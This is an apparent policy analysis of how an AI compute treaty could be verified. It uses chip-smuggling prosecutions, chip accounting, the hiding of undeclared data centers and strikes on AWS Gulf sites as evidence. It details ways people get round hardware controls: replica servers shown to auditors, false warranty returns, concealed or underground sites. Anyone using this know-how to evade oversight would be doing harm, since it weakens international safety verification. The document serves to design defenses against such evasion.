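In December 2025 the US government announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into exports of Nvidia's H100 and the newer H200. Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the owner and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of these chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. About 1,776 of them reached China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which relies on the plea agreement.

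The Wire China, citing court documents, reports that Hao Global's owner ordered 300 boards, holding 2,400 chips, from Lenovo for $55.6 million. The two sides split the order into three transactions, and the first shipment was 32 boards. At the earlier figure of 24 kg per board, those 256 chips weigh about 770 kg and would fit in a van. The chips left lawful custody inside the United States, after an ordinary sale and before export. Federal agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, but the department did not explain what first drew its attention.

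The largest case concerns servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, which is not a defendant. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, a manager and a contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within about three weeks in the spring of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion worth of servers would contain about 80,000 chips.

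Supermicro's compliance staff grew suspicious well before the charges, put holds on shipments and started audits, according to the indictment as described in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). In August 2025 the company's auditors visited a warehouse where the defendants had allegedly set out non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. The defendants allegedly used some of the same replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection that December. The contractor has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, which dates the start of the scheme to about October 2023. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

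A third American case became public on October 1, 2026, when federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes servers that allegedly went to China through third countries. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* identifies those countries as Malaysia and Singapore, where American sellers need no license, and dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024. One lot was 27 H100 servers costing $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At eight chips per server, that is 216 chips. The prosecutors draw on emails and bank records.

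Singapore has its own case against Aperia International and several other firms. Prosecutors there say that two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). The average purchase was 22 servers, or about 180 chips if every server held eight. Together the servers were worth more than $100 million, but Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* notes that the authorities do not claim that every server contained Nvidia chips. The case began with an anonymous tip-off (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The alleged false statements about who would use the servers started in November 2023.

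The fifth case is the least settled. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, runs Nvidia chips in rented Malaysian data centers. Bloomberg, whose figures Epoch AI uses, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired a law firm to take an inventory. Singapore's police and customs have been investigating since February 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist in November 2026.

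The last column of the table gives the longest time each scheme could have gone unnoticed. Investigators usually knew earlier than the public did.

| Case | Value or number | Known lot | Where the chips left lawful custody | From first alleged act to first charges or plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | 256 chips | In the United States, after sale | 12 months |
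| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | $510 million in about three weeks | In Southeast Asia, after delivery to the buyer | 29 months |
| Earthmade | Over $300 million | 216 chips | In transit through Malaysia and Singapore | About three years |
| Aperia | Over $100 million | About 180 chips | On resale in Singapore | 15 months |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 chips not found | Not public | Not established | No charges |

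The lots of 180 to 256 chips matter for dispersal because each holds about as many chips as two small sites. Traders evidently think a few hundred chips are worth the risk of prison. A site with 100 H100s would hold about $3.1 million worth of chips at the 2025 price, and Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the normal price.

### How many chips have leaked in total?

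Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, to reach China in 2023 (CNAS, 2023). *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that about 140,000 did in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That estimate comes from a probability model based on published evidence, and it depends mostly on the number of sellers in China and the volume each one handles.

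Epoch AI published a newer estimate in April 2026. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Its researchers reached the figure by two routes and then combined them:

- They added up the alleged cases, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up for cases that nobody has discovered. This gave a median of about 530,000.
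- They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the chips each seller moves in a year, then added a share for buyers who avoid sellers. This gave about 700,000.

The agreement between the two is less reassuring than it looks. To scale up the known cases, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the smuggling, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It allows for anything from 10% to 80% and says it can't tell from the evidence where in that range the true rate lies. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power on its list of cases. If the chips missing from Megaspeed turn out to be in a warehouse, the list's total will fall by more than a third.

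Criminal cases probably underrepresent smaller trades. Epoch AI recounts that a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 Chinese shops claiming to sell restricted chips in 2024, and that one seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time. A Wall Street Journal investigation found sellers who handled dozens of chips a month. Prosecutors have less reason to pursue deals this small, which also leave fewer records. A treaty that relied on criminal investigations would therefore mostly catch large thefts.

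These totals cover only hardware that entered China, not chips abroad that Chinese customers rent remotely. Even so, they suggest a rough leakage rate for chips that nobody tracks after sale. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock. A 3% leak from a permitted stock of 100,000 chips would be 3,000 chips, almost enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

### Did any of the chips leave a site under constant watch?

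Four of the five cases involve chips that disappeared after they were sold but before they reached a working data center. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the buyer had far too little capacity to store or use the servers it ordered. The Gatekeeper, Earthmade and Aperia chips were with traders and shipping companies when they left lawful custody.

Megaspeed is the harder case, since it operates data centers and officials have visited them. US inspectors checked the company on June 24, 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Malaysia's trade ministry has also visited the data centers but says routine visits do not mean it has cleared a company, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The ministry is checking whether any chips left the country and has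 not announced a finding of wrongdoing. The missing 50,000 chips may have been in storage, on the way to a data center or in China, and nobody has shown that anyone removed them from a running site.

The record supports the view that chips leak mainly during sale, transit and resale. It provides little evidence about how well continuous monitoring works, because none of these places had resident inspectors or live monitoring by an outside body. Smugglers may have avoided running data centers only because buying chips with false papers was easier. If a treaty closed off that route by registering every sale, some of them would target the sites instead.

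A treaty would also change who might steal chips. The defendants in these cases are private traders who, if the charges are true, deceived the manufacturers and sometimes the governments of the countries they traded in. Under a treaty, the most likely culprit in a large diversion would be the host government, which can give orders to the site's owner, the local police and the shipping company. Small sites have little protection against that. But the government would have to involve more people to take the same number of chips from many small sites than from a few large ones, and any of them might talk, as someone did in Singapore.

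If chips are most vulnerable while being moved, the main difference between the two layouts is how many chips they move. The MIRI draft would leave large data centers in place and bring only small clusters to them, so most chips would never travel. Dispersing a hub of 100,000 chips across 1,000 sites would instead move every chip, in 1,000 consignments of about 13 servers. Each consignment would weigh 1.7 tonnes and hold fewer chips than a typical smuggler's lot. The transfer would happen only once, and inspectors could seal and escort the trucks. But it would have to happen before the treaty's other protections were working properly, and later upgrades would require the same number of consignments again.

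If new chips go straight from the factory to small sites, no hub has to be broken up, but just as many deliveries have to reach the right sites. Escorting each delivery is affordable if a country receives chips once or twice in the life of the equipment, but much less so if sites buy a few servers whenever they need them. Parties that choose dispersal should therefore require sites to take deliveries in batches on fixed dates.

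### Counting chips one by one

Nuclear inspectors call the gap between a plant's records and its measured stock "material unaccounted for". With powders and liquids, this gap is almost never zero because of the measurement error described earlier. If a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 8 kg, or one significant quantity, so a gap of that size could come from either measurement error or theft.

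For chips the gap is a whole number:

missing chips = opening count + arrivals − departures − closing count

The number of chips missing from where the register places them should be exactly zero. If one is missing, inspectors know its serial number and can ask the owner to produce it. Nobody can do that with a missing kilogram of plutonium, which may only be a measurement error. Nuclear inspectors call tracking individual items in this way item accounting, and they use it for things like sealed fuel assemblies.

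Staff may also make clerical mistakes, such as moving a server without recording it or mistyping a number. If one entry in a thousand is wrong, a register of 100,000 chips contains 100 errors. Inspectors can resolve each error by finding the chip, so the agreement should set a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which an unresolved entry counts as a missing chip.

If chips are spread across many sites, inspectors could come to treat small discrepancies as normal. Suppose 1,000 sites hold 100 chips each, and each site cannot account for 1% of its stock. An inspector may blame bad paperwork for the one chip missing at each site, but the country as a whole would be missing 1,000 chips. The same loss at a single hub would leave empty space for 125 eight-chip servers, which would be hard to dismiss as a clerical error.

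How much this matters again depends on the limit on training runs. The table uses the same chip speed as before and covers the case where someone gathers the missing chips into one cluster.

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Share of a 100,000-chip stock | Time 1,000 missing chips would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,200 | 3.2% | 3.2 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 0.32% | 116 days |
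| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 0.03% | 12 days |

At the highest limit, an agreement could withstand a 1% annual loss for a while, but more than three years of such losses would add up to enough chips for a prohibited run. At the lowest limit, the whole country could lose only 32 chips, so at least 968 of the 1,000 sites would have to lose none.

An agreement should therefore set no tolerance for individual sites and add up all discrepancies nationally at short intervals. This needs a single register that every site updates, so that a chip leaving one site has to appear at another.

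Replicas can fool inspectors who only count servers. If the charges in the Supermicro case are true, people checking the warehouse in August 2025 were looking at replicas with the right shape and labels. This deception is easier when the servers are in boxes. At a running site, inspectors could have each server perform a short calculation that only the registered number of working chips could finish in time. Location checks of the kind in the US Chip Security Act could do some of this checking remotely, with less travel to small sites.

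Power use is a useful but coarse cross-check. If a site of 100 chips draws half its usual power, inspectors have good reason to visit. But removing one chip lowers the total by about 1%, which is less than power use normally varies with workload.

### Broken chips and spares

The register is weakest when chips leave it lawfully, as when owners return broken ones under warranty and receive replacements. A violator could declare a working chip broken, receive a new one, and send the "broken" chip to an undeclared site. The register would still balance, with 100 chips at the site.

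If owners replace 3% of their chips each year, a stock of 100,000 would produce 3,000 replacements a year. The true rate will vary with the chip model and how heavily the owner uses it. If inspectors accepted the owners' word for all 3,000, a violator could collect nearly a significant quantity for the highest limit every year without creating a discrepancy in the records. To keep unverified returns below 32 a year, the number that matters for the lowest limit, inspectors would have to verify about 99% of them.

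Repairs can also take working chips off site. H100s are mounted on boards of eight, so if the repair company swaps the whole board when one chip fails, seven working chips leave with it. The 3,000 failures could then send up to 24,000 chips through the returns system, almost a quarter of the national stock.

The MIRI draft closes the main gap with the rule, mentioned earlier, that broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The parties would still need a procedure for the time between the breakdown and the certificate. It might work like this:

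1. The owner reports the failure, and the chip stays on the register at that site.
2. Staff put it in a locked cabinet under an inspector's seal.
3. A replacement arrives, and the courier takes the broken part in exchange, under a new seal.
4. A repair center tests the part in front of inspectors, who record it as repaired or watch its destruction.

Seals work much better on a cabinet of chips awaiting the courier than on chips in use, because nobody has a reason to open the cabinet before pickup. A broken seal is therefore a clear sign of trouble. The test at the repair center deters owners from reporting working chips as broken, because an owner whose returned chips often turn out to work will have to explain why.

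Inspectors could also look for sites that report too many failures, but this works badly when sites are small. At a 3% annual failure rate, a site with 100 chips would average three failures a year, and about 33 of 1,000 honest sites would report seven or more by chance. A technician at one site could therefore steal four chips and report them as failed without standing out. A hub of 100,000 chips would average 3,000 failures, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 110, so a few hundred false failures would be noticeable. Inspectors could also detect an organized scheme in which all 1,000 small sites each reported four false failures, because the national total would rise from 3,000 to 7,000.

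Small sites need more spares as well. A replacement could realistically take a month to arrive if owners must give the 14 days' notice in the MIRI draft before any chip moves. To cover a month's failures 97% of the time, a hub would need about 280 spares. Each small site would need at least one for the same assurance, which makes at least 1,000 across the country, or 8,000 if spares come as whole boards. Spares sit idle in storerooms and produce no power readings or job records, so the instruments that monitor running chips would not reveal a missing one. Inspectors would have to rely on seals and counts, in the kind of storage where people checking the Supermicro buyer's stock allegedly found replicas.

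One remedy is to keep the spares at regional bases with the alarm teams described earlier, who would also deliver them and collect the broken parts. Twenty bases would need far fewer spares than a thousand separate storerooms, and an inspector would handle each exchange. But every small site would have less capacity than it is entitled to while it waited for a delivery. Chips from many sites would also still come together at the bases and repair centers, which would need guards and the same standard of inspection as a hub.

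## Which arrangement makes undeclared chips harder to hide?

Undeclared chips are useful to a violator only if it can run them unseen, which requires an undeclared site, one that holds chips without the inspectors' knowledge. Inspectors have to find the building and then recognize that the chips inside are unlawful. Gathering permitted chips in a few sites makes unlawful chips easier to recognize but does little to help inspectors find the building, which is the step where a search is most likely to fail.

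Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI hardware into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden work, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, because small sites leave searchers few signs to detect. The search should at least be temporary, because if every new chip goes from the factory to a monitored site, searchers only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began.

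### What gives a site away

The cooling equipment that helps identify a data center in satellite images also indicates its size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans, estimates the site's power from them, and works out how many chips that power could support. Using this method and regulatory filings, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW and about 199,000 H100-equivalents for one campus in Nebraska. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the true cooling capacity can be half or twice the estimate, depending on fan speed.

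Even large sites vary in appearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that a warehouse can have the same footprint as a data hall, though the trucks and loading bays around it distinguish it. Substations in hot countries may be indoors, and water-cooled chillers usually are. The study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and have no clear signature.

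Electricity records are an independent check because AI sites, unlike most commercial buildings, draw almost the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

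Sales records can reveal chips without anyone observing the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Inspectors who know the owner still have to find the building, but they can ask the company where its chips are.

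Trade records sometimes reveal very small shipments. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The average shipment was worth about as much as one eight-chip server. A violator also has to buy other specialized equipment, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using data center suppliers' documents to look for hidden sites.

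Finally, someone may talk, as at a declared site, but a small site has fewer employees and so fewer potential informants.

### How the signs fade with size

The table summarizes Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of three site sizes. The data center counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which probably misses many company-owned and Chinese sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What else looks like it |
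|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centers above this size, plus mines and heavy industry |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above this size, and millions of other businesses |

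The sharpest change is between the first two rows. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and 10,000 H100s fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is conspicuous. A 1 MW site has no towers, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-meter container. Aircraft and drones provide sharper pictures than satellites, but they show the same ordinary exterior, and the host government can keep them out of its airspace.

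Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites mostly detectable only down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, even when nobody is trying to hide them. They caution that this threshold rests on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer wrote a program to pick out data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed every site below, but there were only four of those, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Detection could therefore start to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. More effort or an intelligence agency's methods might also find smaller sites.

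That gap matters because a violator would need 3,200 H100s to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in one year, and these would draw about 3.2 MW, the same as the largest site that Clymer's program missed. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the violator would need only 32 H100s, which fit in four servers that no outside search is likely to find.

More efficient chips would shrink the signs further. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years and 105,000 in five. This helps a violator only if it can get new chips, which is another reason to track them from the factory.

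### When the owner is hiding it

A government that wants to hide a site can remove most of these signs. It can generate power on site, so that no utility has a record of the load. Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. It can also put the chips underground. Seismic and acoustic sensors may pick up the vibration of fans and compressors there, but only from close by, so they can confirm a suspicion but are of little use in searching a country. Intercepting communications doesn't help much, because the heavy traffic of an ordinary training run stays inside the building.

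The sea is a less conventional place to hide chips. Before *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody had seriously studied whether heat, sound or images would reveal an undersea site. It is also unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They derive a rough upper bound from ownership data, which lack a named owner for 4.5 million chips. Further work could probably trace all but about a million of these. This bound isn't very reassuring because a million H100s could fill a hundred sites of 10,000, although a single site holding them all would draw around 1,000 MW and be nearly impossible to hide.

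To catch countries that cheat in secret, MIRI proposes combining supplier audits, satellite images, power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers. It claims that this makes large covert projects hard to hide, which is consistent with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings. The combination is stronger than any one method because a site disguised as a warehouse may still draw more power than a warehouse would, and one with its own generator may still appear in a supplier's records. All of these signs are weaker for small sites.

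### What the lawful sites change

The argument for consolidation is that inspectors could recognize an illegal cluster by its location, without investigating what it is for. Suppose an electrician sees 40 AI servers in a rented industrial unit. If all the country's lawful chips are in three hubs, the electrician knows that the servers are illegal, and so does anyone who delivered them. If the country has 1,000 lawful sites, the unit could pass for one of them, and the electrician has no particular reason to report it.

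Trade around lawful sites also creates cover. With three hubs, a crate of AI servers going anywhere else is suspicious, but with 1,000 sites, small deliveries and repair visits are routine, so undeclared ones stand out less. The effect would be greater worldwide, because holding the world's frontier chips in lots of 1,000 would take 20,200 sites, roughly as many as the data centers above 0.1 MW that Pilz and Heim estimate exist today.

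The opposing argument is that a complete register works equally well in either layout. Under the registration rule in MIRI's draft, an inspector who finds 320 chips at an address that isn't on the register has found a violation, whether the register lists three sites or a thousand. An electrician could also check the address if the parties published the list.

This reply is right about a perfect register, but a register of a thousand sites will contain mistakes. If 1% of the entries are late or have a wrong address, ten honest sites will look undeclared at any time, and a government caught hiding an eleventh could blame the paperwork. It couldn't plausibly do that with three hubs. The parties could remove most of this excuse by requiring owners to register a site before any chips arrive, and by treating any cluster missing from the register on the day of a visit as undeclared.

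Consolidation also has less effect on the search than the phrase "violation on sight" suggests. Ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mines would still operate, and a hidden AI cluster looks much like them from outside under either arrangement. Either kind of agreement therefore needs a right to inspect suspect sites that the government hasn't declared. The MIRI draft also leaves groups of up to 16 H100s outside the register, so finding a server or two in an office wouldn't by itself prove a violation.

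A hub can also hide undeclared chips itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends checking that data centers don't have hidden rooms for undeclared clusters. In a hub of 100,000 chips, another 3,200 would add about 3% to the power use, which is too little to notice from outside when cooling estimates can be wrong by a factor of two. At a site with 1,000 chips, the same addition would quadruple the load. Inspectors who live at the hub have a good chance of finding a hidden room, particularly if they see the building plans and walk through during construction, but inspectors who visit only occasionally could miss it.

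Using one hub can also free inspectors to search for undeclared chips. By the earlier estimate, resident inspection takes 100 people for one hub and 500 for 100 small sites. If the parties would pay for 500 in either case, a hub leaves 400 to follow up tips, read supplier records and visit suspicious buildings. Since the search is the weaker part of the system, these extra searchers may be worth more than the easier recognition of undeclared chips.

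### How much could stay hidden

Neither layout helps inspectors find chips that a government hid before the agreement began. To notice that chips are missing, inspectors need to know how many the country had, and estimates of national stocks are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply, including computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is 3 million wide, enough for 30 hubs of 100,000 H100s each.

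The most detailed estimate of what a state could hide comes from Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to locate all existing chips and move them to data centers that both can audit. A supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort that started diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power (median estimate, with an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

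Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says that the parties could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it is closer to a bad case than to the central estimate. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan says that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled to China through 2025 is about 3% of the world's stock, but many of those may be in data centers that inspectors would find.

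All of the Plan A figures are judgements by people who favor an agreement, and the project's researchers list covert projects among the subjects that need more work. Half a percent of the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents is 100,000 chips, as many as the entire permitted stock in the earlier example and enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days.

Astral Codex Ten reports that even 1.5% of the world's computing power would take more than a decade to produce AI good enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox likewise say that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. But in Plan A the permitted projects keep training larger models, so a secret project has to catch up with models that are still advancing. Under a fixed cap, the permitted models stop advancing, so a violator only has to exceed the cap to get ahead.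 These claims are therefore much less reassuring under a strict cap, unless the parties also restrict research that would let a small project do more with its chips.

The Plan A authors also point out that a growing stock demands a higher percentage of certainty. If the parties want to rule out a secret run that uses h chips, and the world has N chips, the share of computing power that inspectors have to vouch for is:

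required share = 1 − h / N

The table applies this to year-long runs. The larger stock is the scenario's assumption for the start of 2029.

| World stock of H100-equivalents | Limit of 10^26 FLOP (3,200 chips) | Limit of 10^24 FLOP (32 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 99.984% | 99.99984% |
| 200 million | 99.9984% | 99.999984% |

Tracing 99.5% of the chips falls far short of every figure in the table. If the parties track new chips from the factory, growth doesn't add to the number in undeclared sites, and the hidden stock slowly wears out. At the 3% annual failure rate assumed earlier, though, a hidden cluster would still have 86% of its chips after five years. Growth does make inspecting declared sites harder, because the same secret run becomes smaller relative to the lawful activity around it. Inspectors would have to explain ten times as much computing while leaving no more of it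 unexplained than before.

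## Who could seize or destroy the chips in a few large hubs?

Anyone who wants to seize or destroy a declared hub can easily find it. The host government could expel the inspectors and keep the hub. Another country could bomb it, sabotage it or capture it in a war. A faction inside the country, such as army officers or the hub's managers, could seize it against the government's wishes.

The table compares these dangers for a stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents and a prohibited run of 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that separate sites can train one model together, with the losses Sevilla estimated, and uses a margin of one year.

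| | 1 hub of 100,000 | 10 hubs of 10,000 | 1,000 sites of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host government: length of a run on all the chips where they are | 12 days | 18 days | 45 days |
| Outside power: sites it must disable to prevent a run within a year | 1 | All 10 | About 930 |
| Faction: fewest sites it must hold, and for how long | 1 for 12 days | 1 for 116 days | About 75 for a year |
| First sign that outsiders notice | Inspectors sent home | Inspectors sent home | Instruments going silent |

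An attacker would have to disable all ten medium-sized hubs to stop the run, because any one of them could finish it in 116 days. If the sites were small, the attacker would have to leave fewer than about 75 working, because that many could finish the run within a year.

### When the host government expels the inspectors

A host government can take a hub without soldiers because it already controls the land, the police and usually the electricity. It may also have legal powers over the owner. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that governments can compel companies to disclose data or change their operations.

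A seizure order goes to the owner, so the number of sites matters less than the number of owners. If one cloud company runs 300 small sites remotely, the government can take over all of them with one order. Spreading the chips out delays their use for a large run more than it delays the seizure.

At a single hub, the run can start the same day, and other governments would have 12 days to agree on what happened, choose a response and carry it out. With a thousand small sites, they would have at least 45 days, plus the time the host needs to connect them.

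But the hub gives them a much clearer warning, because sending home 100 resident inspectors is an unmistakable breach. At small sites that inspectors watch mostly through instruments, a host could blame lost signals on power cuts or faulty equipment. Under the earlier assumption, honest sites would produce about 19 unexplained alarms a week. If another 75 sites went silent in the same week, inspectors would notice, but the host might gain several days by promising repairs.

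### Why some drafters want a single switch

MIRI's researchers and Koopmanschap and Barten give the ability to disable a hub from one point as one of the reasons to consolidate chips. The draft's commentary on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies doesn't call for governments to build hubs far from cities, on the expectation that others could shut down a data center without much collateral damage. It mentions that a different treaty could treat AI data centers as military facilities.

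Before bombing a hub, governments could stop supplying spare parts and software updates, sabotage the cooling system with a cyberattack, or ask the operator to switch off the power. If these measures failed, they could strike the substation first, then the data halls. Each measure takes much less effort against one hub than against a thousand sites.

The first measure works only if someone at the site is willing to switch off the power. Once the host has expelled the inspectors, it controls the switch, and a hub with its own generators can keep running even if others cut the grid connection. Commercial customers already worry about this. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive, says in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that a key question in the Gulf is "who has the big kill switch". Placing a hub in another country would transfer control of the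 switch from the hub's owners to the host.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

If the host won't turn off the hub, others have to shut it down from outside. The attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf show how quickly an outside power can disable a large site and how long the damage can last.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings, disrupted their power supply, and led to water damage from fire suppression (Fortune, 2026).

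The drones seem to have hit only a small part of the equipment. The Czech article *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, from Centrum.cz, describes an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. At the UAE site with the worst reported damage, 14 racks were out of service and the strike had affected five more. The building had also lost its cooling and taken in water. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that an attacker can shut down a site without destroying most of its servers.

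AWS had planned for the loss of a single site by grouping several separate data centers into a region so that they can back each other up. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the attack disabled two of the three UAE groups at once and impaired one in Bahrain, which defeated the usual backup plans. Such groups typically lie within about 100 km of each other, according to Centrum.cz. That separation protects against a fire or a failed generator, but an attacker with hundreds of drones can reach all of them in one night.

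The attacks continued while AWS was trying to make repairs. A second AWS site in Bahrain was damaged in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports a later cruise missile strike in Bahrain, after which Iranian state media claimed that the site was destroyed.

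More than six months after the first strikes, AWS had restored only five services each in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain, while more than 130 in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain remained disrupted (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*). On September 15, AWS said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, but was still working on two others in the UAE (Arab News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*). Some customers permanently lost their data (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). AWS has promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

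The comparison with an AI hub is imperfect. The damaged sites were ordinary cloud data centers, and Hindustan Times notes that AI data centers tend to be much larger and therefore easier targets. They are also worth more, with a 100 MW hub worth about $5 billion at the article's estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt. But Iran was at war and had sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the UAE, so the UAE's defenders had much more to stop than a single raid.

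### How the threat of attack changes a hub

Iranian attacks have led Gulf officials to consider spreading out their data centers. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites four sources who said that a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are also considering underground halls, sites inside mountains and air defenses. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned.

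A hub that can survive Iranian drones could also survive a strike by governments enforcing the treaty. Parties that want to be able to disable a hub by force would therefore have to limit its defenses, and few hosts with hostile neighbors would accept that. Brookings doubts that hardening would be reliable anyway, because a sustained swarm of cheap drones might overwhelm the defenses, or an attacker could hit the power supply outside the protected building.

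The threat also makes owners reluctant to reveal where their sites are. Watters told The National that Oracle prefers not to say where all its Gulf data centers are, in case hostile groups find out. A treaty would require the company to report every address to an international body whose members might include its enemies.

Listing hubs in a register reveals little, since satellites can already find sites above 10 MW. In April, Iran published a video with a map purporting to show where the first part of the UAE campus was being built, and two people later confirmed the location to Reuters. Listing small sites reveals more, because the register could be the only complete list of them. The parties could reduce the risk by giving the full list only to the inspectorate and letting each government check particular entries.

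### What a strike leaves behind

Destroying a building's power supply is much easier than destroying its chips. Drone damage to 19 racks, as at the AWS site, would affect about 0.6% of the chips in a 100,000-chip hub. The remaining chips would have no power until the owner repaired the building or moved the chips elsewhere.

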